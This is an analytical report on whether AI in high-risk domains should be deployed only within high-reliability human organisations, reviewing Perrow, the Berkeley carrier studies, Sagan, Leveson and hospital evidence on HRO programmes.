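# Whether AI should be deployed in high-risk domains only within a high-reliability human organisation

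## The claim and the theory behind it

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and some nuclear power plants. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, drew on studies of such organisations in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that where an error could be catastrophic, people should use AI only if the humans and machines together work as an HRO. In this report, "the reliability condition" means this rule, and "the combined organisation" means the people, procedures and AI systems that together carry out a task.

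Dietterich's own example is a police force that sets up cameras at a public event and uses software to compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of people wanted on arrest warrants. Most of the matches are wrong, as they were in the South Wales deployments he cites. He thinks the force could still meet the condition if staff checked every match, looked for patterns among the wrong ones, and kept the warrants and photographs in order. But if the same software is in the body camera of an officer confronting somebody who may be armed, the officer has no time to check anything. Dietterich found it hard to imagine an organisational design that would let someone in a firefight handle the technology properly. The rule therefore allows the software at the event but not in the body camera.

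The case for the rule depends on an older dispute among sociologists and political scientists over whether any organisation can run dangerous technology for decades without a disaster.

### Perrow and Three Mile Island

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, took the pessimistic side in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote in response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

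At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, retells Perrow's version in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), in which moisture from a leaky seal had got into an unrelated system and shut the pumps off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves the cause open. Emergency pumps came on, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down, as it should have, but its core kept giving off heat. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. By thirteen seconds after the feedwater pumps stopped, the relief valve had stuck open and control-room instruments showed it as closed.

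The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, then had to work out what was wrong. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so they judged it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer. When the pressurizer was close to filling up, they cut back the emergency cooling water, which the core badly needed. According to Scharre, they found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Part of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

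Each of these faults was ordinary, and a maintenance crew could have fixed any of them in an afternoon. Perrow attributed the accident to "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". The seal, the tag and the relief valve were not supposed to affect one another. He called this kind of accident a normal accident and traced it to two properties of the system. The first is complexity, which means that the parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see as they happen. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too fast for people to step in. A large bureaucracy is also complex, but a misplaced file seldom wrecks it because somebody has time to notice and correct the mistake.

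"Normal" here means that one should expect such an accident eventually, not that it is frequent. Perrow reasons that engineers cannot list all the interactions in a complex system, so they cannot design out all the bad ones, and with enough years of operation one of these will occur. Nor can engineers say accurately how often, because their estimates leave out the interactions they failed to foresee. Trying harder helps, he granted, but for some systems it does not help enough. Society must then accept the risk, shut the system down or radically redesign it, and he did not list good management as a remedy.

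Dietterich summarises Perrow as arguing that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with sufficiently many feedback loops. This leaves out tight coupling, which is part of Perrow's original argument. The omission matters for a rule about AI because software that acts faster than its operators can react tightens the coupling of whatever system it joins, even if the task was simple before and the software rarely makes mistakes.

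### The Berkeley studies

The optimistic side began with three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley: Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. In the mid-1980s they looked for organisations that seemed bound to fail but had not. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names three: the electricity grid of the Pacific Gas & Electric Company, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Roberts's later history of the project, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the same company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant instead of the grid.

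On the Berkeley account, these organisations differed from most firms because they could not learn by making mistakes and correcting them. An air traffic control centre would be shut down if it relied on collisions to learn how to prevent them. Roberts describes a reluctance to proceed by trial and error "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". The organisations also had to keep up a demanding level of service, so they could not make themselves safer by doing less.

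The researchers found one delicate job done almost without fault on aircraft carriers, where conditions seem to make such reliability unlikely. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck among live weapons and machines that crews refuel with the engines running. Half the officers leave each year, and nearly the whole crew turns over every forty months. Nobody aboard knows every task, and much of the knowledge was never written down. The job is to set four arresting-gear engines, which use cables to stop the aircraft, for the weight and speed of each landing aircraft. In April 1987, with the researchers aboard, the USS *Enterprise* took its 250,000th arrested landing. That made about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

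Crews did not have to report a wrong setting if somebody caught it in time, so the figures omit near misses, which did no harm but would have if circumstances had been slightly different. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives a longer series, in which the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy also introduced new decks, landing aids and aircraft over those decades, so organisation can explain only part of the fall.

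None of this refutes Perrow outright. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes high-reliability theory as claiming that accident rates can be very low, but never zero. The two schools disagree about how low the rate can go in a complex, tightly coupled system, and whether management can get it that low. Critics have since questioned how the Berkeley group chose and defined its cases, and *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both schools overlook how armed forces buy and develop their software.

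### What the staff do

In 1999 Karl Weick, an early member of the Berkeley project, worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld to condense the findings into five practices. Dietterich takes his list from theirs.

Preoccupation with failure comes first. Staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen. Such failures are too rare to learn from, so staff study every small lapse and near miss, and they treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They "assume that each day will be a bad day", as Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* puts it. This only works if people report their own mistakes. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, describes a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all aircraft. An engineer who admitted a costly mistake received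 champagne. Weick and his co-authors also drew on Amy Edmondson's study of hospital nursing, which found that better-led units reported more errors because their staff felt free to speak. A low count of reported errors may therefore mean either that an organisation is careful or that its staff are afraid to report.

Reluctance to simplify interpretations means habitually considering more than one explanation. Managers hire people with unusual training, rotate them between jobs, and have colleagues challenge the accepted reading of an event. On the carriers, turnover helped. Young officers arrived with new ideas, old chief petty officers argued for tradition and experience, and together they kept re-examining procedures that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. Officers from many units also worked out the next day's flying by arguing in person and by telephone, and appealed to a superior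 only when they could not agree. The operators at Three Mile Island made the kind of error this practice is meant to prevent when they relied on the water level in the pressurizer to judge the level in the reactor, which no gauge measured.

In the practice that Weick and his colleagues called sensitivity to operations, a few people always hold a detailed picture of what the system is doing at that moment, and keep asking whether its known inputs explain its behaviour. During a carrier landing, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels at once, which sounds like chatter to an outsider. Rochlin and colleagues came to see that veterans were monitoring for anything that did not fit, while hardly listening to the words, and that they reacted almost at once when they heard it. Two separate stations repeated the arresting-gear settings, and as many as a dozen people in different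 parts of the ship might follow them. Roberts counted twenty kinds of communication device on a nuclear-powered carrier, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice.

Commitment to resilience means preparing for surprises that the organisation fails to prevent. Teams rehearse for them by combining familiar procedures in new ways and by forming groups on the spot to handle problems that belong to no department. A ship has no bunks for a reserve crew, so the Navy relied on people with other duties as its reserves. Most officers and many senior enlisted men could do several jobs besides their own. Some units ran below capacity so that they could take over from one that failed. The Combat Direction Center, the room from which officers fight the ship, had no duplicate, but every task done there had a backup on the carrier or elsewhere in the battle group.

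The last practice is called "underspecification of structures" in the 1999 paper and in Dietterich's 2018 note. Weick and Sutcliffe later recast it as "deference to expertise", the name Dietterich uses in a set of slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. The emphasis changes with the name. In the note, he stresses a loose structure in which anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and word of an anomaly spreads through the whole organisation in the hope that the right person hears it. The slides focus on who decides in a crisis, when authority passes to the person who can solve the problem, whatever that person's rank.

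A rule for AI needs to cover both the power to halt an operation and the power to make decisions about it. These powers differ because a suspicion is enough to justify stopping an operation, while repairing it takes knowledge. On the carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had halt authority, the recognised power of a person or a system to stop operations. Under the proper circumstances, that sailor had a duty to suspend flying at once, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise the judgement afterwards, but they did not punish a mistaken halt, and they often praised a correct one in public. According to Roberts, other decisions followed the hierarchy in routine operations, but experts made them when the tempo rose.

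The practices bear on both of Perrow's properties. Arguing, cross-checking and constant talk help people understand a complex system. Spare capacity and the right to halt loosen the coupling by giving people more time to act. Weick and his co-authors themselves held that such alertness counters the dangers Perrow described. If they are right, the practices depend on people having time to intervene. When a machine finishes its work before anyone can doubt it, even a well-drilled crew can do little except deal with the results.

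### The argument from premises

Dietterich's note is short and he does not number his steps. Set out in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Powerful technology magnifies design errors and human failures. An angry man with only his fists can hurt few people; with a machine gun he can kill hundreds.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, and people are considering it for settings in which an error by the software or by its users could be catastrophic.
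3. A human organisation deploys every AI system, so the errors that count are those of the people and the machine combined.
4. In such settings, only a combined organisation that works with high reliability avoids catastrophic errors.
5. Therefore people should deploy AI in such settings only within an organisation of that kind.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, which can be read in two ways, and Dietterich moves between them without saying so. If "high reliability" simply means having very few serious accidents, the premise is close to the truism that only organisations that avoid disasters avoid disasters, and it gives a regulator nothing to inspect. If it means following the five practices, the premise has content and a regulator could check it, but the Berkeley studies do not establish it. They describe a handful of organisations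 that followed these practices and had few accidents. To show that the practices are necessary, one would also need to know how organisations without them fared at equally dangerous work. To show that they are sufficient, one would need to know whether other organisations followed them and still failed.

The note's conclusion also depends on an unstated value judgement that avoiding a catastrophe justifies giving up whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime. That may well be true for a weapon, but it is less obvious for a surgical robot, because a patient who goes without it also bears a risk.

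Dietterich works through only one application in any detail, the comparison of police cameras at events with body cameras. For weapons he relies on Scharre. He explains in a revised version of the note, AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), that *Army of None* first drew his attention to high-reliability organisations with its account of how the US Navy retrained the crews of its Aegis air-defence ships after one of the ships shot down an Iranian airliner. He reports Scharre as suggesting that autonomous weapons are safe only in the hands of such an organisation. Scharre is more pessimistic in the book, where he doubts that high-reliability practices can be enough for fully autonomous weapons in war, because the people who make an organisation reliable are absent while the weapon operates. He writes that safety there "requires something more", namely machines that are highly reliable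 by themselves, and he knows of no precedent for them.

Dietterich mentions self-driving cars once in the 2018 note, in a list that also includes surgical robots and critical infrastructure. He does not mention algorithmic trading, although Scharre had already treated the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" as a case of machines acting too fast for their supervisors. Applying the rule to cars or markets therefore extends it beyond what Dietterich argued in the note, and needs its own evidence.

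### Why copies of a system fail alike

Scharre gives a reason to think that AI strains an organisation in a way that earlier machinery and human staff did not. In the 2016 paper, he points out that a flaw in one piece of software is likely to be in every identical copy. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, will almost never make precisely the same mistake, and he sees this variety as a natural protection against mass failure.

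Suppose a thousand people each face a decision, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting it wrong. On average there will be one mistake, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose a thousand copies of one program replace them, and all the copies go wrong together under a condition that arises one time in a thousand. The average is still one mistake, so the two arrangements look equally safe if only average error rates are compared. But with the program, there are no mistakes 999 times out of 1,000, and all thousand copies fail at once the remaining time.

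An organisation can usually absorb one error, but it is harder to absorb a correlated failure, in which the same error occurs at once in many copies of a system or in several supposedly separate checks. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the damage that all systems of a type, not just one, could do before anybody corrects them.

The carriers guarded against correlated failure by separating the work. The four arresting-gear engines stood in different compartments, and separate teams set them by hand, so all four could go wrong together only if the error came from the tower, where further checks applied. Ordinary machinery can lack such separation too, as at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, when a single tsunami swamped twelve of the thirteen backup generators, all of them on low ground. The problem is harder to see with software, because two copies of a program on different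 continents look separate but share the same faults. Using a second copy to check the first therefore adds very little, so Dietterich wants AI systems built from several different models.

Scharre's contrast between people and machines needs a qualification, because the variety of human judgement protects an organisation only as long as people exercise it. He provides the evidence himself. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft after a human operator approved the engagement. An internal Army investigation later blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews who share their training and habits can all make the same mistake, and crews who defer to a machine will repeat its mistakes.

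### Three strengths of the rule

Dietterich states his rule in three ways that are easy to run together. They ask for very different amounts of proof.

| Version | Dietterich's position | What somebody has to show | A police force with sound plans and no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Do not deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability | To block a use: that no workable organisation could handle it | May proceed |
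| Maintenance | Deploy AI only in organisations that maintain high reliability | To permit a use: that the organisation is reliable now and stays so | Must wait, or start where errors do little harm |
| Assurance | Do not deploy AI unless we can ensure that the organisation is highly reliable | To permit a use: grounds for confidence in advance | Must wait until somebody can give such grounds |

The impossibility version is the second lesson Dietterich draws from the HRO studies, and the one he uses to argue against body cameras. It rules out deployment only where high reliability is impossible. A careless police force could therefore satisfy it, because a careful force in the same position might have succeeded.

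The maintenance version closes both the 2018 note and the AIhub text. It applies to the actual organisation, which can stop qualifying. A force that met the condition one year and then cut its checking staff would have to switch the system off. The assurance version comes from the slides, under the heading of a "desideratum", a thing to be wished for, so Dietterich may have meant it less strictly than it sounds. Read literally, it is the most demanding version, because even a perfectly reliable organisation would fail it if nobody was yet in a position to know that it was reliable. Neither the assurance version nor the note's closing sentence mentions high-risk settings, but the rest of the note concerns high-risk applications from its abstract onward, so neither can be read as covering a film recommender.

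Both of the stricter versions have the same problem. The organisations the Berkeley group admired became reliable by doing the dangerous work over many years. Rochlin and his colleagues describe a ship as the only reliable manual for its own operation. If an organisation can become reliable with a technology only by using it, but may not use it until it is reliable, no new organisation can start using the technology.

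The Navy got round this with the workup, a period of training at sea before each deployment. The crew of a carrier fresh from the yard spent weeks handling single aircraft, then many more weeks with gradually more aircraft on deck, until they could run the tight sequences of launch and recovery that operations required. When the Navy shortened one ship's workup by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a hard mid-ocean exercise. They managed, but the researchers aboard could see that the risk to people and equipment had gone up.

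## Whether high reliability can be built, measured and kept

The Navy's workup succeeds because the Navy already knows how to run a carrier and has enough experienced people to teach a new crew. Police forces and car companies that adopt AI have neither advantage. The reliability condition can guide them only if organisations can become reliable on purpose, outsiders can tell when they have, and the reliability lasts. The Berkeley researchers did not set out to answer these questions, and most of the direct evidence comes from hospitals, which have tried since the 2000s to copy what the researchers saw.

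### How the Berkeley group chose its cases

Bourrier explains in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011) that the group picked sites that were already safe, deciding beforehand which organisations counted as highly reliable. The researchers never meant to test a large sample to see which qualified, and they never regarded NASA as an HRO. Three senior researchers followed two carriers for three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft, so that no one person's impressions dominated. Bourrier finds little else on record about how they worked.

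Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has been the most persistent critic of this design. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that the group selected on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the result one hopes to explain. For example, someone who visits only hospitals with low death rates might find that all of them hold a meeting every morning. The visitor couldn't tell whether the meeting helps explain the low death rates without checking whether hospitals with high death rates hold it too.

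Perrow also accused the researchers of "going native", or growing too close to their hosts to judge them. Bourrier defends the fieldwork, noting that the Berkeley group watched crews at work on ordinary days, whereas Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after something had gone wrong, when causes are easier to see. Direct observation is a good reason to trust the group's account of what the crews did, but it does not supply the missing comparison.

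The founders claimed less than their later admirers did. Rochlin wrote that the group's purpose was not to make things work better. According to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022), La Porte concluded in 1996 that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organisations could not simply apply them. This caution answers some criticism of the Berkeley work, but it raises a problem for Dietterich's rule, because a regulator who used the five practices as a checklist would be doing what La Porte advised against.

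Researchers have also disagreed about how to define high reliability. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that most hazardous work could fail at any second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organisation could have a fatal accident every day and still pass. They want accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and say carrier landings do rather badly on that measure compared with many other risky activities. Dekker and colleagues report that the Berkeley group did use relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement and power cuts per hour of service. Rochlin came to regret the label "high reliability" and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been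 better. That label claims less, but a regulator still needs to know whether the organisation is reliable.

### Sagan's near-accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, brought the dispute to a wide audience with *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Bourrier credits him with presenting the Berkeley work as the optimistic theory and Perrow's as the pessimistic one. Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found a long series of near misses, even though the weapons' keepers had strong reasons to avoid accidents and a lot of money to spend on preventing them.

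One came during the Cuban missile crisis, on the night of 25 October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and gave the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, and their planes were already moving when a car drove out to stop them.

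Sagan also distrusted backups. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could tell headquarters whether silence from the base meant an attack or a broken line. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one of the bombs had exploded, headquarters might have mistaken the accident for an attack, which is the error the flights were meant to prevent.

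Sagan argues that such events persist for political reasons. After a near miss, commanders find it easier to blame an operator than to admit a flaw in the design or the procedures. Operators therefore learn to keep quiet, secrecy stops one unit from hearing about another's mistakes, and the official record leaves out some of what went wrong. HRO writers expect an organisation to learn from its near misses, but Sagan argues that its members often have good reasons to prevent this.

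La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994), denying that the two theories were rivals and describing his own research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow also responded to Sagan's book in the same journal, but did not make the same argument. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in more than sixty years. The incidents Sagan collected are therefore consistent with either great luck or robust defences, and they do not settle which theory is right.

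His argument about blame matters more to the reliability condition than his count of near misses. A regulator would judge an organisation largely by the organisation's own records. If an honest report can end somebody's career or the organisation's permission to operate, the regulator should expect those records to make the work look better than it is.

### Whether the sites were really tightly coupled

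The Berkeley group described the sites it studied as complex and tightly coupled, so their safety seemed to count against Perrow. Leveson and colleagues argue that most of the sites were neither. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and phases of flight, limit the interactions between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake before it matters. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. On this view, the studies show that loosely coupled systems can be safe, which Perrow never disputed.

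Part of the dispute is about who deserves credit for the slack. Controllers keep aircraft apart because people designed the system that way and continue to enforce it, so an HRO theorist could fairly call the loose coupling an achievement of the organisation. But that reply makes the spare time a cause of the safety, and the five practices then have little to offer an organisation whose machines leave no spare time.

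The evidence for Perrow's theory is no stronger. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet both have few accidents. Mining, which he placed low on his chart, has always been dangerous. He conceded in a footnote that he might have based some of his coupling ratings on a rough idea of how often each system had accidents. If so, accident counts cannot test his theory, because he had already used them to build it.

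Leveson and colleagues then list what else the admired organisations had in common, and these conditions bear directly on AI:

- **Knowledge.** La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote that HRO staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Most risky technologies have to operate without such knowledge.
- **Stability.** Air traffic control had hardly changed in thirty years, partly because attempts to modernise it had failed. Carriers took up the angled deck and the steam catapult slowly, over decades.
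- **Purpose.** Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel a day's flying without serious loss. A company that must sell something, or a ship at war, has other goals that compete with safety.

Dulac and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a sign that combat erodes high reliability. But they say they found no statistics comparing carrier operations in peace and war.

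Their most useful observation for anyone designing an AI system is that the lowest-ranking sailor could safely have the power to call off a landing because calling it off always led to a safe state, with little other traffic about. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. The pilot still needs the right to break off, but the airport has to make this safe through its runways and procedures, because the pilot cannot see enough of the whole system to do so alone. If everyone has the power to stop a machine, somebody must therefore also make sure that stopping it does no harm.

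### A reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues argue that HRO theorists treat reliability and safety as the same thing, although either can exist without the other. They give the example of nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design, which have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

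NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, shows how a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. When the lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals in the sensors. Engineers knew about this noise and considered it normal. But the programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software switched off the engines, and the lander fell to the surface. The legs, the engines and the software had all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would affect each other. A second copy of the program would also have switched off the engines.

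An organisation can also be safe but unreliable without any machinery failing. A carrier could cut its accident rate by landing aircraft slowly, only in perfect weather and only with its best pilots. It would be safer, but it would often fail to launch or recover aircraft when the fleet needed them, and most of its pilots would be unready for combat. Dulac and colleagues give a smaller example, an operator who breaks a written procedure because following it would be dangerous that day. The operator is unreliable by the engineer's definition but makes the plant safer. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, followed their training and made things worse.

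HRO writers can answer that they never meant reliability in the engineer's sense. Dekker and colleagues explain that Weick thought a reliable crew varies what it does as circumstances change, and only its way of noticing and making sense of events stays constant. Dekker and colleagues also think the label has come to fit the findings badly. Much of this part of the dispute is therefore about a word, but the word matters when somebody has to show compliance. An HRO has few serious accidents, so a rule that requires one is requiring safety. A supplier cannot meet that requirement with figures on how often its software performs to specification, since the software on the lost Mars lander would have scored perfectly.

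### What happened when hospitals tried

In a 2000 report, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed more Americans than road accidents, and hospitals began to look to aviation and nuclear power for help. Many have since deliberately introduced the HRO practices. They train staff to prevent errors, appoint colleagues as safety coaches, hold short daily meetings about risks, and investigate mishaps more thoroughly. Most evaluations mainly measure serious safety events, in which a departure from good practice seriously harms a patient.

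The VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which reviews research for the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined this work in 2019, before the department began its own programme. It found seven health organisations, mostly children's hospitals, that had measured the effects. A later review, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026), covers eleven studies from 2016 to 2025. The table gives the main results on serious harm from both reviews.

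| Hospitals | Design | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio network of eight children's hospitals | Before and after, 2 years | Down 55% |
| Nationwide Children's Hospital | Before and after, 2 years | Down 83% |
| Cincinnati Children's Hospital | Before and after, 4 years | Down 67% |
| Genesis Health System | Before and after, 9 years | Down 100% |
| 32 US children's hospitals | Before and after, 3 years | Down 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 events per 10,000 patient days |
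| 25 US children's hospitals | Comparison of more and less advanced hospitals at one time | No significant link with overall progress |
| Truman VA hospital | Before and after, 3 years, against the VA average | No significant change |
| 139 VA facilities | 18 early starters against 121 others | No significant difference |

The first four results are striking, but the VA Evidence Synthesis Program rated the strength of the evidence as low. None of the four programmes had a comparison group from the same period, and hospitals were also introducing electronic records and better treatment for particular diseases at the time. All four hired the same consulting firm. The reviewers thought the benefit grew with time, but the 83 per cent fall after two years is larger than the 67 per cent fall after four. At Cincinnati, staff rated communication as less open after the programme than before it, and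 saw no improvement in how managers responded to mistakes. If harm fell there while openness declined, something other than the mechanism in HRO theory may have caused the fall.

These programmes are also expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide Children's Hospital increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. A hospital that spends so much more on finding and fixing errors might well become safer whichever theory it follows.

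The VA's programme gave researchers the best comparison so far. In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) followed 139 facilities from 2019 to 2023. Eighteen began the programme in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021, and the team compared the first group with all the others. According to Morales and colleagues, the early starters improved more on survey questions about fair treatment after mistakes and openness about errors. The gap was small for teamwork, where scores rose by 4.87 points at the early sites and 4.41 at the others. Staff at the early sites also reported more safety events. But the groups did not differ significantly in events that caused death or permanent harm, and less serious harmful events rose slightly at the early sites while falling elsewhere.

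Several things could have hidden a real benefit. The other facilities started only one or two years later, so the study compares facilities that had more time in the programme with facilities that had less. The department had chosen the first eighteen partly for their good safety records, which left them less room to improve. The pandemic also began partway through the study. Morales and colleagues suggest that harmful events rose because staff had become better at noticing and reporting them. They may be right, but if a fall in reported harm counts as success and a rise counts as better reporting, these figures can never be evidence against the programme.

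The pilot for that programme, at the Truman hospital in Missouri, had a similar outcome. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) found that reports of minor events rose sharply, as the theory predicts, while the rate of serious events did not change. Potentially serious events that staff caught in time fell from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients. Deaths and complications also fell relative to the VA average, but this happened immediately, which seems too soon for a change of culture to be the cause.

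Together, the studies give good grounds for thinking that a hospital can change how its staff discuss and report errors. Almost all the evidence that this prevents the worst harm comes from studies without a proper comparison, and the largest study with one found no such evidence. Fricke, Galligan and colleagues (2025) applied stricter standards to the literature in *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* and found only two studies worth including.

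Timothy Vogus, a management scholar at Vanderbilt University who trained under Weick and Sutcliffe, is more hopeful about the practices, but he calls it a "fundamental failing in the literature" that nobody has a tested way to make an unreliable organisation highly reliable (*In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles*, Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025). The aircraft carriers and control rooms were already reliable when researchers arrived, so nobody saw how they became reliable. He describes a Canadian health system that assembled existing safety tools and expected high reliability to follow, but its staff took "commitment to resilience" to mean that each of them should cope better with stress.

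### Measuring it

A regulator enforcing the reliability condition would need a way to score an organisation before a disaster happened. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, offers a tool called Oro 2.0. Hospital leaders rate their institution on fourteen components, each on a four-stage scale from "beginning" to "approaching". The VA Evidence Synthesis Program judged it the best tool available. In a trial of the underlying model at 46 children's hospitals, the answers were consistent with one another, and scores for safety culture dropped after major reorganisations, as one would hope of a valid measure.

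It is unclear whether a high score means less harm. In the study of 25 children's hospitals, which Morales and colleagues summarise, the odds ratio for serious harm was 0.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). A ratio below one means that higher scores went with less harm, but this interval includes one, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Higher scores on the safety culture questions were more clearly associated with less harm, with an odds ratio of 0.63 (0.42 to 0.95). Asking only leaders is a further weakness. A Canadian survey of 136 hospital leaders found board members and administrators less likely to see safety problems than the doctors and nurses in leadership posts.

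On Vogus and Sutcliffe's Safety Organizing Scale, nurses rate nine statements about how their unit behaves, such as whether they discuss mistakes and how to learn from them. Vogus stresses that the scale describes a group, so the answers must come from people who work together rather than a scattered sample of individual staff. In related research with Dawn Iacobucci, he surveyed 1,685 nurses and found fewer medication errors and falls where hospitals hired, trained and organised staff in ways meant to support reliability. The study looked at one point in time, so it cannot show whether these practices came before the better results.

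Both instruments were built for research and improvement, where nobody gains much by cheating. If permission to use an AI system depended on the score, staff and managers would have a reason to give the answers that score well, and Sagan's argument about self-serving records would apply to the questionnaire too. Direct counts of harm are harder to fake but slow to show a change. At the starting rate in the 32 children's hospitals, a hospital with 100,000 annual patient days would average about eight serious events a year, so a fall of a third in any one year could easily be luck.

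Vogus would look for more reports of near misses and errors, good survey results and a long period without harm. An inspector could reasonably ask for all of these, interview junior staff as well, and look closer if the evidence conflicts. This would expose some bad organisations, but nobody has shown that it would identify the safe ones.

### How reliability decays

One children's intensive care unit became highly reliable but did not stay that way. According to Vogus's account of research by Peter Madsen and others, a new leader who knew the literature on high-reliability organisations had staff from different professions visit patients together, and deferred to the respiratory therapists on anything to do with breathing, even when a higher-ranking doctor was present. The unit's performance improved markedly. When the leader left, staff went back to keeping to their own roles and talking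 less, and performance was soon as poor as before.

An aircraft carrier, by contrast, stays reliable despite high crew turnover, probably because constantly replacing people has forced the Navy to build its practices into training, pre-deployment exercises and overlapping postings. The intensive care unit depended on one person to keep reminding everybody. Turnover is therefore most dangerous where an organisation has never had to plan for it. An AI project that relies on a few committed founders seems to resemble the intensive care unit in this respect.

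Production pressure works more gradually. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Leveson and colleagues cite it as a sign of what managers really wanted, whatever they said about safety. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that let it fly with unresolved problems. Each waiver may have been defensible on its own, but staff who sign thousands of them come to see them as normal.

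A long period without accidents makes precautions look wasteful, so managers cut them. Usually nothing happens, because most precautions are idle on most days, so the cut seems justified and the next one is easier. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* models recurring patterns in which flaws in safety culture lead to accidents over time, tracing how one change feeds back into another. Dekker and colleagues add that organisations seldom revise their view of the risks until the evidence is overwhelming, and by then that evidence may be an accident. They recommend giving someone the authority and resources to override the schedule, and spending more on safety when it seems least affordable.

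This makes the maintenance version of Dietterich's rule much more demanding than a one-time licence. An inspector would have to return after a change of leadership, a budget cut or a major software update, and after several uneventful years, when the organisation would be most confident of passing.

### AI developers as candidates

Little of the HRO literature concerns the companies that build AI. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes based on about ten hours of reading, recommends that they track small failures, audit their own practices and resist simple explanations. Its author is less sure about deferring to expertise, since the best AI designers may not be the best at foreseeing how AI could go wrong. The larger doubt is that a flaw in an AI model may stay hidden until long after the decisions that caused it, whereas a mistake on a flight deck or a ward is usually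 noticed quickly enough for the crew to learn from it. The author suspects that aircraft design or research on dangerous pathogens would be a closer comparison. The author also takes some encouragement from a hospital programme that cut serious events to zero over nine years, although there was no comparison group.

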